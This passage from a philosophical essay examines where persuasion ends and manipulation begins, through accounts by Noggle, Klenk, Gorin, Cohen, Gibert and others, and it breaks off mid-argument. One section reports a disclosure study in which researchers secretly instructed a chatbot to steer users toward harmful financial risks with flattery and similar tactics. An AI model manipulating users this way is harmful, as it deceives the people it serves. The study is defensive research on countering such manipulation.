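Pressure accounts for nagging but not for Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers the examples but doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation mixes elements of both, but some cases involve only one. Friends who truthfully tell a boy that they will laugh at him if he won't smoke are pressuring him without deceiving him.

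Noggle later tried to identify what trickery and pressure have in common. He defended the resulting theory in a 2025 book, and *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) discusses its four main elements. He now thinks that manipulative pressure works when, and because, the receiver acts from weakness of will, choosing what she herself considers the worse option. This is also a mistake, but in choosing rather than in believing or feeling. The boy who thinks smoking is stupid but smokes because his friends are watching makes this mistake. On this theory, then, manipulation in general is influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake.

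The encyclopedia's author leaves open whether the claim about weakness of will is convincing, and cites doubts raised by Shlomo Cohen. Nagging shows why one might doubt it. Suppose the phone costs 300, and the mother thinks her son could easily do without it. She also expects two months of daily arguments, and would gladly pay 10 to avoid each one. Avoiding them all is worth about 600 to her, so she buys the phone. That was sensible given what her son was going to do, so she hasn't made a mistake or acted against her better judgement.

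The judgement criterion has the same problem with this case. The mother noticed everything relevant, weighed it correctly and was free to reject any bad argument her son gave. If he manipulated her, he did so without damaging her capacity to judge or exploiting its limits.

The best explanation may be that he changed her situation, as Smith changed the admitting officer's by climbing the water tower. In Barnhill's example, a couple are arguing about a camping trip, and one of them calls out to the children to ask who wants to go. The other then agrees to go, to avoid disappointing the children. Barnhill calls this manipulating a situation, and sets it aside because she has no account that covers both this and manipulating a person.

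If the mother's case belongs with these, her complaint is that her son imposed a burden on her and then offered to remove it. This is a milder form of the complaint people have about coercion, and it has little to do with how well she reasons. But much real nagging wears people down until they stop weighing anything, and then both the Mistake Account and the judgement criterion apply.

### Whose standard makes it a mistake?

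Anyone who defines manipulation as causing mistakes has to say who decides what counts as a mistake. Imagine two advisers, Anna and Ben, who each frighten a client by warning of a market crash. Anna believes a crash is coming, but the evidence is against her and her client's fear is excessive. Ben thinks the danger is slight and exaggerates it to get a sale, but he has misread the evidence and his client is right to be afraid.

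If we judge an influence by the influencer's own standards, as Noggle did in 1996 and Mills also does, Ben is manipulating his client and Anna isn't. If we use an objective standard, as Jason Hanna thinks we should, Anna is manipulating and Ben isn't. Barnhill suspects that we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

Each standard has problems. The influencer's standard fits the way we think about lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes what he says. It also gives the right answer about Al, who sincerely passes on false evidence that Clint has a bomb. But it means that a fanatic who wildly exaggerates some danger in his own mind never manipulates anyone by frightening them, because he thinks their terror is appropriate. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's view influencer-centred, and the fanatic is a problem for views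 of that kind. Under an objective standard, the fanatic does count as a manipulator, but so does Anna, who made an honest error, while Ben does not, because he was lucky.

The choice probably depends on what we want the word for. Ben has behaved worse, which matters if we are deciding whom to blame, but Anna's client needs more help. The judgement criterion contains a little of both standards. Fear can damage someone's judgement whatever the influencer believes, but an influencer who exploits the limits of that judgement normally knows he is doing so. Other critics of Noggle doubt that a manipulator has to intend any mistake.

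### Manipulation as hidden influence

The second rival view defines manipulation by whether the influence is hidden, not by whether it plants a mistake. In 1981 Alan Ware described manipulation as influence that the receiver doesn't know about or doesn't understand. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known modern version in 2019. They defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that someone isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. If the adviser had printed the fee on the first page of her brochure, it would not have been hidden, even if the client hadn't read it, because the client could easily have found it.

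There is a good argument for this view. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that persuasion and coercion both have to happen in the open, because people can't be persuaded by a reason or coerced by a threat they haven't noticed. Iago's plan, however, would fail if Othello knew about it. So hiddenness separates manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't reflect critically on an influence they haven't noticed.

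The view fits framing effects, misdirection and some uses of language. The political theorist Robert Goodin gives the example of the American government renaming its War Department the Department of Defense. Defence presupposes a threat, so people who accept the name also accept that someone is threatening the country, often without considering whether anyone is.

The view has much more trouble with tactics everyone can see. As Noggle observes, nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips often work on people who know perfectly well what is happening. Janice may understand what her father is doing and cancel her holiday anyway. Joel Rudinow gives the most awkward example for the view. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife, who wants him to stay at home, starts to seduce him. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him, and she immediately admits it. Rudinow and Barnhill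 both think she is manipulating him, even though she has hidden neither her aim nor her method.

One reply is that the influence may be visible as long as the intention behind it is hidden. Radim Belohrad holds a view of this kind. It fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, and an adviser who pretends to have no stake in which fund her client picks, but it doesn't fit the teenager, whose intention to get a phone is obvious. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to plausibly deny his intentions. But the boys who want their friend to smoke don't need to deny anything, because their pressure would work just as well if they announced their intentions.

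Jongepier and Klenk mention some other replies. One is that open pressure may be mild coercion rather than manipulation. This is plausible for the mother who buys the phone to end the arguments, but not for Jones, whose wife doesn't threaten him. Another is that an influence may count as manipulation if the manipulator only *tries* to hide it. This would cover companies whose customers have long since seen through their tricks, but not Mrs Jones, who isn't trying to hide anything.

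A more promising idea is that people can know about an influence in one sense but not in another, as when they are absorbed in a website or enthralled by a date. Jones may know what his wife is doing in only the first sense, since he can't make much use of the knowledge. But this changes the question from whether the influence is hidden to whether he can use what he knows, which is a question about his capacity to judge.

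Some hidden influences seem harmless. Planners sometimes plant trees closer together on a bend to get drivers to slow down, and not every driver knows this. If the bend is dangerous, the trees help drivers respond to a danger they might otherwise underestimate. But hiding an influence is a very good way to stop people from judging it, so it is a common part of manipulation. Barnhill calls it a favourite technique of manipulators.

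### Does disclosure restore judgement?

If manipulation depends on ignorance, one remedy is to tell people what is going on. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, use disclosure to measure how manipulative an influence is. They first separate manipulation from honest influence by two conditions, suitable reason and testimonial honesty. Roughly, the influencer must offer reasons that she herself finds suitable, and must present them truthfully. Their "hypothetical disclosure test" is then to imagine the influencer telling the receiver what she is doing and why, and to consider what difference this would make.

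Suppose the adviser says, "I keep mentioning the crash because frightened clients don't ask about fees." Her client would probably ask about the fee at once, so her method is highly manipulative by this test. Now suppose a firm tells its clients, "We put the cheapest fund first because many people choose from the top of the list." Most would probably not mind, so the arrangement is at worst mildly manipulative.

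The disclosure has to come from the influencer. If the client sees through the adviser by himself, Dowding and Oprea don't think this makes her attempt any less manipulative. This is sensible, because otherwise a manipulator could make her conduct less manipulative by choosing victims clever enough to see through it.

The test is less useful for influences that never depended on concealment. Even if Mrs Jones discloses everything, her husband may still miss his game. If we went only by whether the influence still works, she would hardly count as manipulative. The result also depends on how people react to being told. A client might reject a good fund because he dislikes the thought of being steered, which has no bearing on the fund's quality.

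In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an influence is disclosed to them during a conversation. They recruited 488 adults in the United States to ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards something harmful, such as taking high financial risks, and had given it 17 manipulative tactics to draw on, including flattery and appeals to authority.

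Everyone sent seven to ten messages. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned 238 people that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it contained. They could click on the reply to see which phrase contained the tactic, how it might be working on them and what hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 people saw no warnings or tags.

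Participants rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those who saw no disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those who saw disclosures moved 3.3 points, 78% less. After allowing for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9 to 16.3. People who saw the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

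This is strong evidence that disclosure can weaken an influence, at least within one conversation, but weaker evidence that it restored anyone's judgement. The chatbot always steered people towards something harmful, so anyone who responded to the warning by distrusting everything it said would have done well. To tell discernment from general suspicion, the researchers would have needed to mix good advice with bad and see whether people still accepted the good advice.

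The participants' replies are a little more encouraging. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the group that saw disclosures. In 28.4% of them, people argued with the substance of what the chatbot had said, which we would hope to see from someone exercising judgement. They challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Another 40.5% contained no resistance, though the count includes messages sent before the warning appeared. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but they may simply have been easier to persuade.

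Confidence, however, rose by about 11 points in both groups, so people who had learned that their adviser was manipulative gained about as much confidence in their opinions as people who hadn't.

The remaining 3.3 points could be influence that survived disclosure, but they could also have other explanations. The warning came after three replies, so some of the movement may have happened before it. Participants also chose from topics on which their initial ratings were among their lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people are asked again, whatever happens in between. Nobody in the study talked to an honest chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the movement in either group came from this tendency. The 12-point difference between the groups is much more reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

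The disclosures were also better than most people would get. The researchers took the tags from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which an ordinary user would never see. When two of them labeled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier findings that disclosure can backfire, for instance by increasing the pressure people feel to follow advice they distrust. A client whose adviser has just admitted that she earns a commission may find it harder to refuse, because refusing would now seem to accuse the adviser of bias.

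So there are different reasons why an influence may still work after it is disclosed. The receiver may have thought about it and decided it was fair, or, like Jones, he may know what is happening and be unable to do much about it. Disclosure may even have added pressure. When people keep choosing the same thing after learning about a nudge, this shows that the nudge didn't depend on their ignorance, but not that they judged well.

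Researchers could find out more by varying the merits of the choice while keeping the disclosure the same. Suppose a firm tells its clients that people tend to pick the fund at the top of the list, and most still pick the cheap fund that the firm has put there. They may have used the warning, compared the fees and agreed with the firm. But if just as many pick the top fund when it charges 2%, they are still following the order of the list, and the warning has not changed how they choose.

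## The view that manipulation lies in the influencer's carelessness about reasons

Suppose an adviser gives her client only true statements and sound arguments, and he understands them. Under the judgement criterion, she has persuaded him. Under Noggle's Mistake Account, she hasn't manipulated him, because she hasn't got him to make a mistake. Some philosophers think this doesn't settle whether she manipulated him, because they would also want to know why she chose those arguments and whether she would have used bad ones just as readily.

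### Good reasons as levers

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues against what he takes to be the dominant view, that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the receiver's rational capacities. He considers increasingly generous readings of "subvert" and finds a counterexample to each.

If subverting someone's reason means actively interfering with it, a doctor doesn't subvert a patient's reason when he only frames a risk to use a bias she already has. Dr Rasmussin has already decided not to give an expensive treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who insists on having it. He truthfully tells her the death rate instead of the survival rate, and she "refuses" the treatment.

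Perhaps subverting reason means stopping it from serving the person's own ends. But suppose Jacques believes that he would have no reason to live if there were no God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments against God's existence in the hope that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. On this account of subversion, James doesn't manipulate him. One can reply that reason is supposed to lead people to what they *really* have reason to do, and that Jacques's reason failed him.

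Gorin argues against this last version with a case in which the manipulator's receivers do the right thing for good reasons. Candidate Green is running for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She would lose if she centred her campaign on this, so she asks polling experts what voters care about and decides in advance to adopt whatever policies will win, whether or not she supports them. She argues for them persuasively, wins, and then pursues emissions cuts that most of her voters oppose. Even if the popular policies were also the correct ones, so that Green's voters acted on good reasons, Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively.

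He points out that Claudia Mills's remark about reasons as causal levers applies to good reasons too. Good reasons may work as well as bad ones, and someone who cares only about what works will use them when they work.

Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* develops this into an account of manipulation. Influence tracks reasons when it moves people towards a belief or choice only as far as good reasons support it, and Gorin concludes that manipulators deliberately use influence that doesn't. A sincere persuader who notices halfway through that her argument is unsound will normally stop, even if her listener is accepting it, because she wants him to be convinced for the right reasons. Green would presumably carry on. Gorin calls it "normative luck" that her voters ended up with sound opinions.

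Gorin's account also covers manipulators who mean well. Nathaniel's mother, Mildred, has dementia and an infection. She won't go to hospital for any reason he gives her, but she would go if her late husband told her to. When she mistakes Nathaniel for his father, he plays along and tells her to go. He would presumably drop the pretence if he learned that the hospital could do nothing for her, so his aim tracks her reasons, but he chose the pretence only because it would work. Gorin doesn't think this has to be wrong. His final principle exempts influence on people who are decisively unresponsive to reasons, if they have good reason to do what the influencer wants. He also admits that failing to track reasons could be what distinguishes manipulation without being what makes it wrong.

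### Recklessness, and Joan's presents

Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice. In a passage that Werner quotes, she says that it involves arrogance, because the manipulative person supposes that other people's decisions are hers to make. A manipulative person who is also paternalistic presumes to know other people's needs and weaknesses better than they do. Manipulativeness is a fault in how someone approaches people generally, so it needn't affect every conversation she has.

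Baron also holds that a manipulator combines the aim of getting someone to do what she wants with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal", as Jongepier and Klenk quote her. This is a weaker condition than the one in Noggle's 1996 definition, which requires the manipulator to intend the receiver to fall short of some ideal, because a reckless person may not care whether the receiver does.

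Baron still thinks manipulation requires some kind of intention. She finds it strange for someone to apologise for manipulating you by saying they didn't mean to and didn't realise they were doing it, because this apology implies that people can manipulate by accident.

Kate Manne's example of Joan makes the apology seem less strange. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. She sincerely thinks she is being generous, but the presents serve to make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne counts them as manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If somebody pointed it out, Joan might well say that she hadn't realised. Her relatives may really have neglected her, in which case their guilt is appropriate. The objection is then that her presents would have made them feel guilty whether or not they deserved it.

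Michael Klenk, whose account relies least on intention, thinks manipulation is careless influence. Whether an influencer is manipulating someone depends on what best explains her choice of method. She is manipulating him if she chose it because it would get him to do what she wanted, without caring whether it revealed any reasons to him, but not if she chose it because it would reveal reasons to him.

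This view deals well with nagging, a case that is difficult for both the judgement criterion and the Mistake Account. The teenager who wanted a phone didn't choose nagging for what it would reveal about phones. The same goes for Mrs Jones and her open seduction of her husband.

The account has more trouble with coercion. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that people who coerce others do care about reasons, because a threat works only on someone who can see that it gives him a good reason to comply. But a robber chooses a gun because it works. Green also needed voters who could follow an argument, so if relying on someone's grasp of reasons counts as caring about reasons, Green cares about them too. The account may also count too much as manipulation. A man who wears cologne on a date chose it for its effect, and it reveals no reasons to anyone. Jongepier and Klenk ask whether manipulation is possible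 only where people owe each other this sort of care, or whether such cases are harmless manipulation. The first option is closer to how people talk, but it requires explaining when we owe one another reasons.

### Werner's egoist

Werner's main example against Noggle's 1996 definition is Egon, an egoist who believes that other people are in their ideal condition when they serve his interests. However much Egon deceives people for his own benefit, the definition doesn't count him as a manipulator, just as it doesn't count the fanatic who thinks other people's terror is appropriate. The more self-centred an influencer's idea of other people's good, the less often the definition applies to him, though one would expect it to apply more often.

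Werner thinks the reverse error is even stronger evidence against the definition. Suppose Egon, in a moment of sympathy, tells someone a truth that helps her and puts him at a disadvantage. He believes he has led her away from her ideal condition, so he counts as a manipulator under the definition.

The definition also offers little guidance to someone who wants to avoid manipulating people. She has to decide by her own standards what would be ideal for the receiver. If she imagines herself in his place with her own values, the answer may have little to do with his good, but if she imagines having his values as well, she is no longer using her own standards.

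The carelessness view handles Egon better, since he usually chooses his methods for what they will do for him, but doesn't in his moment of sympathy. Werner grants that Klenk's account is more transparent than Noggle's, because it states a norm that applies directly to how people deal with each other. A well-meaning influencer can also usually tell whether she would still say something if she found out it was wrong. But one of Werner's objections applies to the carelessness view too. If manipulation depends on the influencer's state of mind, other people often can't tell whether it has taken place.

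### Two advisers, one argument

Carla and David each advise a client to choose a fund that charges 0.5% over one that charges 2%. They show him the same fees and calculation and answer the same questions, and he judges equally well in both offices. Carla would have withdrawn her advice if she had found a mistake in it. David recommends the cheaper fund because his firm is paying a bonus on it this month, and he would have told a frightening story about a market crash if he had expected that to work better. Is David manipulating the client?

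Those who say yes can point out that David isn't doing what he seems to be doing. The client thinks they are working out which fund is better, while David is working out what will sway the client. In a similar example from Gorin, Carlos tells his boss after a poor performance review that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes it, but he would have said the same if he had thought it incompetent. Though she is right about her work, she misunderstands why he is praising it. Gorin proposes a norm against hiding one's intentions when they matter to the other person's intentions or interests, and David breaks it.

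One can reply that David would have done something wrong in other circumstances but didn't in these. The client has the fees and the calculation, and they are as accurate coming from David as from anyone else. If David is manipulating him, it's hard to see why a barrister who would have argued the opposite case for the same money isn't manipulating the jury.

Moreover, in the examples that make carelessness look manipulative, the people influenced are usually also uninformed or mistaken about the influencer. Green's voters didn't know what she mainly intended to do in office. In another of Gorin's cases, a speaker gives someone two months of honest advice and sound arguments so that he will later believe an enormous lie. The advice is good, but the listener forms a false opinion of the speaker. He reasons well from evidence selected to mislead him, much as Bianca did when Al gave her false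 evidence about a bomb. Gorin tries to remove this feature by having the speaker leave the country before telling the lie, so that the listener never has a lie to guard against. But the listener is still wrong about the sort of person he was trusting.

A defender of the carelessness view can reply that we can't judge from one meeting. Suppose David sees 100 clients in a year, each with 100,000 to invest and each better off in the cheap fund. His bonus is on the cheap fund for half the year and on the expensive one for the other half. If he persuades them all, and the meetings are evenly spread, 50 clients end up in the expensive fund and each pay an extra 1,500 in the first year, or 75,000 in total. Carla's clients pay nothing extra. The client who heard the good argument from David was lucky to meet him in a month when his bonus was on the cheap fund.

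This is an excellent reason to avoid David, but it concerns the other 50 clients. We can blame a drunk driver for being reckless even if he gets home without injuring anyone. Similarly, David may be manipulative, in Baron's sense of having the vice, without having manipulated this client.

The answer probably depends on how much the client took on trust. If he could check everything that mattered, David's motives made no difference to him. But if he accepted David's word that the two funds hold much the same shares, he was relying on David to care whether this was true. David knew he didn't care, and the client had no way to know it. By exploiting this information asymmetry, David fails the judgement criterion too, even if what he said about the shares was correct. Few clients check everything, so an adviser's carelessness will usually matter, though mainly because of the position it puts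 the client in.

### A checkout page that nobody designed

An online shop lets software vary its checkout page and keep whatever sells most. Out of every 10,000 visitors, 300 buy something when the page shows the delivery charge at the start, and 360 do when it shows the charge at the last step. The software keeps the version that shows the charge last. A week later it tries a clearer size guide. Sales rise to 380 per 10,000 visitors, and it keeps that too. Nobody at the shop chose either change or knows why it works.

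As Jongepier and Klenk explain, most accounts require a manipulator to be at least capable of having intentions. If software isn't, it can only be a tool, however much it strengthens the influence of the people who use it. Beyond this minimum, philosophers disagree about how much intention manipulation involves. Applied to the late delivery charge, four of their views come out roughly like this:

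| View | What manipulation requires | Is the shop manipulating its customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Noggle in 1996 | An intention to move people away from what the influencer thinks is ideal for them | Only if someone there wanted customers to overlook the charge |
| Baron | An aim, with recklessness about how one achieves it | Yes, if it wanted sales and didn't care how the page produced them |
| Manne | A purpose behind the behaviour, which the influencer may not recognise | Possibly, even if the staff sincerely think the page is convenient |
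| Klenk | A method chosen for its effect, whether or not it reveals reasons | Yes, and perhaps the page itself is manipulative |

Noggle's definition has the awkward implication that a shop could avoid manipulating anyone by automating its design and never looking at what the software chose. Baron's view avoids this, because the managers were fairly clearly reckless in wanting sales and leaving the choice of method to software that measured only sales. Manne's view is harder to apply to a shop, which, unlike Joan, has no single mind in which to look for an unacknowledged motive.

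On Klenk's view, the page might be manipulative even if no person were at fault. That depends on whether a manipulator must be capable of following norms of care, a question Jongepier and Klenk leave open. A thermostat, for example, is indifferent to reasons, but nobody would call it careless. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a Cardiff University blog post, offers a possible compromise by concentrating on "non-accidental" influence. The late charge fits that description because it is on the page as a result of raising sales, while a page that confused customers only through bad design would not.

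Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, raises the same problem about systems that produce text and images. He cites evidence that these systems can mislead users even when no one designed them to. He asks how we should evaluate influence that no identifiable human intention explains, but doesn't settle the question.

The size guide is a problem for any view that relies on carelessness alone. The software selected the size guide and the late charge with equal indifference, but the size guide helps customers choose clothes that fit, while the late charge probably works because people who have filled in three pages don't want to start again. If indifferent selection were enough for manipulation, the size guide would be manipulative, and few people would accept that. The shop's carelessness is a good reason to inspect everything the software selects, but the inspectors would still have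 to find out how each change affects customers' judgement before they knew which to remove.

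## Doubts that there is a line, or that it carries moral weight

Some philosophers doubt that there is a line between persuasion and manipulation. Most vague words are vague along a single scale. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, for example, but everyone agrees that hair is what counts. In 1995 Felicia Ackerman argued that "manipulation" is vague in a more troublesome way, which she called combinatorial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she connects the word with features including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct, inhibiting rational deliberation and playing on non-rational impulses. None of these features is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an adviser's sales talk and still disagree about whether she manipulated her client, without either misusing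 the word.

### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen (2025) develops this doubt into a full theory in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which means that its cases resemble one another as members of a family do, and that a case is more typical the more of the relevant features it has. Cohen lists ten:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
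- the intensity of that intention
- getting into the receiver's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the receiver
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
- making the receiver a pawn in a grand plan
- how little anyone would expect influence in that situation

The judgement criterion rests on only two of these features, exploiting a vulnerability and subverting rational control. Even if each feature were either present or absent, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, and many features come in degrees.

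Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that a metaphor unites cases of manipulation. He points out that argument and other kinds of influence are nearly always mixed. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, and the listener doesn't assess the speaker's tone as a reason. As such a mixture gradually changes, he says, we reach a point where we start to see one person as operating another like a machine. He calls this mechanification, and thinks that to see an influence this way is to see it as manipulation. A plain lie may not count as manipulation. In one of his examples, a grumpy man who knows where the market is tells a passer-by that he has no clue. He deceives the passer-by without needing to understand how the passer-by's mind works.

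### The beggar and the master's degree

Cohen (2025) argues in *An Elusive Concept* against existing definitions of manipulation, mainly by example. Two of the examples are hard to reconcile with the view that manipulation must harm the receiver's judgement.

In the first, a beggar watches a family until they go into a shop that sells expensive chocolates, and then asks the father for money. The father would have walked past him in the street a minute earlier. In the shop, his hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates make the beggar's need look more urgent. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated the father, even though the father acts on his own values when he gives.

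In the second, Michael gives Rachel excellent advice to stop looking for a job in a bad market and take a master's degree. He plans to do the same. But he has noticed that she has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plans by keeping a straight face and speaking without enthusiasm. Cohen thinks this is manipulative too, though Michael's only purpose is to give her good advice.

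The beggar's case is easier. The chocolates inform the father's judgement by drawing his attention to something he himself thinks important. But if he gave mainly to avoid embarrassment, the beggar was using pressure, which was already a problem for the judgement criterion in the case of the nagging teenager.

Michael's case is harder. He works around a limit in Rachel's judgement so that she can give a good reason its proper weight. He neither damages her judgement nor exploits its weakness. Yet he is managing her, and many people would probably call that manipulative, if only slightly.

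Cohen also objects to every definition of manipulation on the grounds that we need to recognise manipulation before we can use a definition of it. Suppose a man wants to meet a woman's friend. He tells the woman, truthfully, that she would make useful contacts at a party, hoping that she will bring the friend. Cohen thinks the man's hidden motive would matter if he approached her knowing that she was interested in him, but not if she had asked him whether to go. Gorin's definition, for example, doesn't take into account who started the conversation. Cohen's objection also applies to Sunstein's requirement that influence "sufficiently" engage reflection, because how much is sufficient depends on prevailing norms, and Cohen doesn't think a definition can capture those norms.

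This seems right, and it also applies to the word "exploit". How far a saleswoman may profit from a customer's impatience depends partly on what people in that town tolerate from shops. But some cases are clear whatever the local norms, and not every purpose needs a definition. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics we can often skip the definition, identify the feature that led someone to call an influence manipulative, and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Exploiting the limits of someone's judgement could be such a feature, even if plenty of manipulation lacks it.

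### Manipulation as a lubricant

Cohen also denies that manipulation is "even typically bad". To show how common it is, he describes an ordinary morning. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed. Your small daughter won't take off her pyjamas, so you challenge her to a dressing race and say that winning would prove how grown up she is. You greet your grouchy landlord on the stairs with a big smile to stay on his good side. Cohen thinks that influence like this helps social life run smoothly, and that manipulation seems bad only because we think of the worst examples.

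Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, goes further and argues that manipulation is often essential to politeness and to protecting people's privacy, both of which are ways of respecting them. For example, a host may steer the conversation away from a guest's divorce. Openly asking the guest whether to change the subject would defeat the purpose.

The usual reply is that Cohen uses "manipulation" more broadly than most people do. People who call an influence manipulation generally mean to criticise it, and even if we adopt his neutral sense, we still have to explain what makes some manipulation wrong. Whether manipulation is *typically* bad also depends on which cases we include. There are more harmless cases if we count the host as manipulating his guest than if we think he is only being tactful.

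The daughter is a better example for Cohen, because we can call her case manipulation without using the word loosely. Her father plays on her wish to be grown up, which has little to do with the merits of getting dressed, and he can do so because she is too young to notice. This is manipulation by the judgement criterion, but hardly anyone would think he had wronged her.

### Gibert's rival explanation of the wrong

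Sophie Gibert thinks that cases like this are common among adults too, and that philosophers have drawn the wrong lesson from the bad ones. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs* 51 (2023), 4), she argues against what she calls the Reasoning View, on which manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences someone's practical reasoning. Anyone who uses the judgement criterion to explain why manipulation is wrong holds a view of this kind. On her alternative, the Reductive View, manipulating someone is wrong only when, and because, it infringes one of their other rights against interference.

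Her argument depends on influences that make people reason worse without seeming wrong at all. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes several of them:

- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he will take foolish risks.
- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the sweaters seem cheap.
- A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, to win over the jury.
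- A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity.

If none of these people has done anything that even needs an excuse, then making someone reason worse can't be what makes manipulation wrong.

Parmer doubts that the examples are so innocent. People do argue about the ethics of tactics in courtrooms, negotiations and games, so a philosopher can't settle the matter by reporting her own intuition. Gibert points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology, but nobody owes him one for locking him up either, and locking people up is still wrong unless something special justifies it. Parmer also thinks that where the tactics are acceptable, the conventions of a competition can explain why. Competitors accept conventions that permit such tactics because the competition as a whole produces something worth having, such as knowledge or enjoyment.

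That explanation works well for basketball, where players expect taunts and can learn to ignore them, but less well for the shop, where the customer came to buy a sweater and hasn't agreed to compete with anyone. So if showing him the suits first is harmless, that is probably because it costs him little.

Gibert's other difficulty is saying which rights wrongful manipulation infringes. In a case she discusses, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and that it would be very hard to construct one that included a right against being misled but none against being manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar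 worry, that Gibert needs rights we have some independent reason to believe in.

Renzo, another of Gibert's critics, gives an account that conflicts directly with hers. He holds that manipulators make other people's reasoning part of their own plans. If he is right, manipulation involves a wrong of its own, whatever other rights it infringes.

Molly's case suggests that the two sides may be closer than they appear. Her remark works because Tom doesn't know how Sue feels and will draw a bad inference about it. The most natural reason to give him a right against being misled is that he needs to be able to rely on his own judgement about such things. If the right protects that ability, Gibert's explanation includes the judgement criterion after all. She would still be right that worsening someone's reasoning is not always enough to wrong them.

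### People who still choose for themselves

In a 2005 paper, Sarah Buss objects to the common idea that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. She argues that a manipulator usually relies on the other person to make a choice, so that person remains autonomous. She also argues that autonomous people would have no reason to reject manipulation in general, because manipulation and deception are "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which often involves a good deal of manipulation and may require it. A man who waits a day before answering a message, so as not to seem too eager, is trying to affect someone's feelings without giving her a reason. She may do the same to him, and neither would necessarily want a rule against it.

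One reply to the first half is that autonomy involves more than choosing. Othello decides for himself what to do about his wife, but Iago has made sure his decision won't get him what he wants. We can reasonably call people less autonomous if false beliefs keep them from achieving the ends they have chosen. The reply to the second half is that the manipulation that lovers would agree to isn't the wrongful kind.

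The second reply is weaker than it looks, because it leaves open what makes the wrongful kind wrongful. But the judgement criterion doesn't depend on showing that manipulation reduces autonomy. Renzo grants that when Al tricks Bianca into believing that Clint has a bomb, she is as autonomous as she would be if the lighting had misled her. He thinks Al has wronged her by using her judgement. Buss's point that she still chooses for herself doesn't count against this, because Al's plan depends on her choosing.

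### When giving reasons is the problem

Other objections concern the supposedly innocent side of the line. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), George Tsai argues that offering someone reasons can itself be paternalistic. The offer may come from distrust of her ability to find or weigh the reasons herself, and it may intrude on her deliberation. Suppose a woman has just begun to think about leaving her job, and her brother sends her a long and accurate memo on why she should stay. Even though he has given her only good arguments, she may feel that he has taken over a decision she wanted to think through alone.

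Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, replies that Tsai's examples depend on factors unrelated to rational persuasion as a method. In the brother's case, the fault could be his timing or his low opinion of her, and either would be just as insulting if he had said nothing. Galley thinks that *withholding* reasons can also be paternalistic. A professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready but decides she isn't capable of weighing it, and keeps quiet. Galley thinks he has failed to respect her as someone who can respond to reasons.

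Galley makes a similar reply to Terry Price, who worries that a persuader may get people to defer to him instead of thinking for themselves. Rational persuasion aims to get the other person to appreciate the reasons, so it fails if she merely defers. But a persuader can want her to understand his reasons and still leave her no room to argue back, and Galley agrees that this is disrespectful.

Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, makes a more general argument about beliefs with two properties. First, the person maintains the belief largely for personal reasons unrelated to whether it is true. The psychologist Dan Kahan points out that one ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but he could lose his friends by holding an opinion they reject. Second, the person or people around him see the belief as a sign that he is good at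 weighing evidence. Marshall thinks many political beliefs, and some religious and academic ones, have both properties.

Now suppose Nora wants to change her brother's mind about climate policy, and everyone at his church shares his present view. Marshall thinks she has three options, and that there is a presumption against each:

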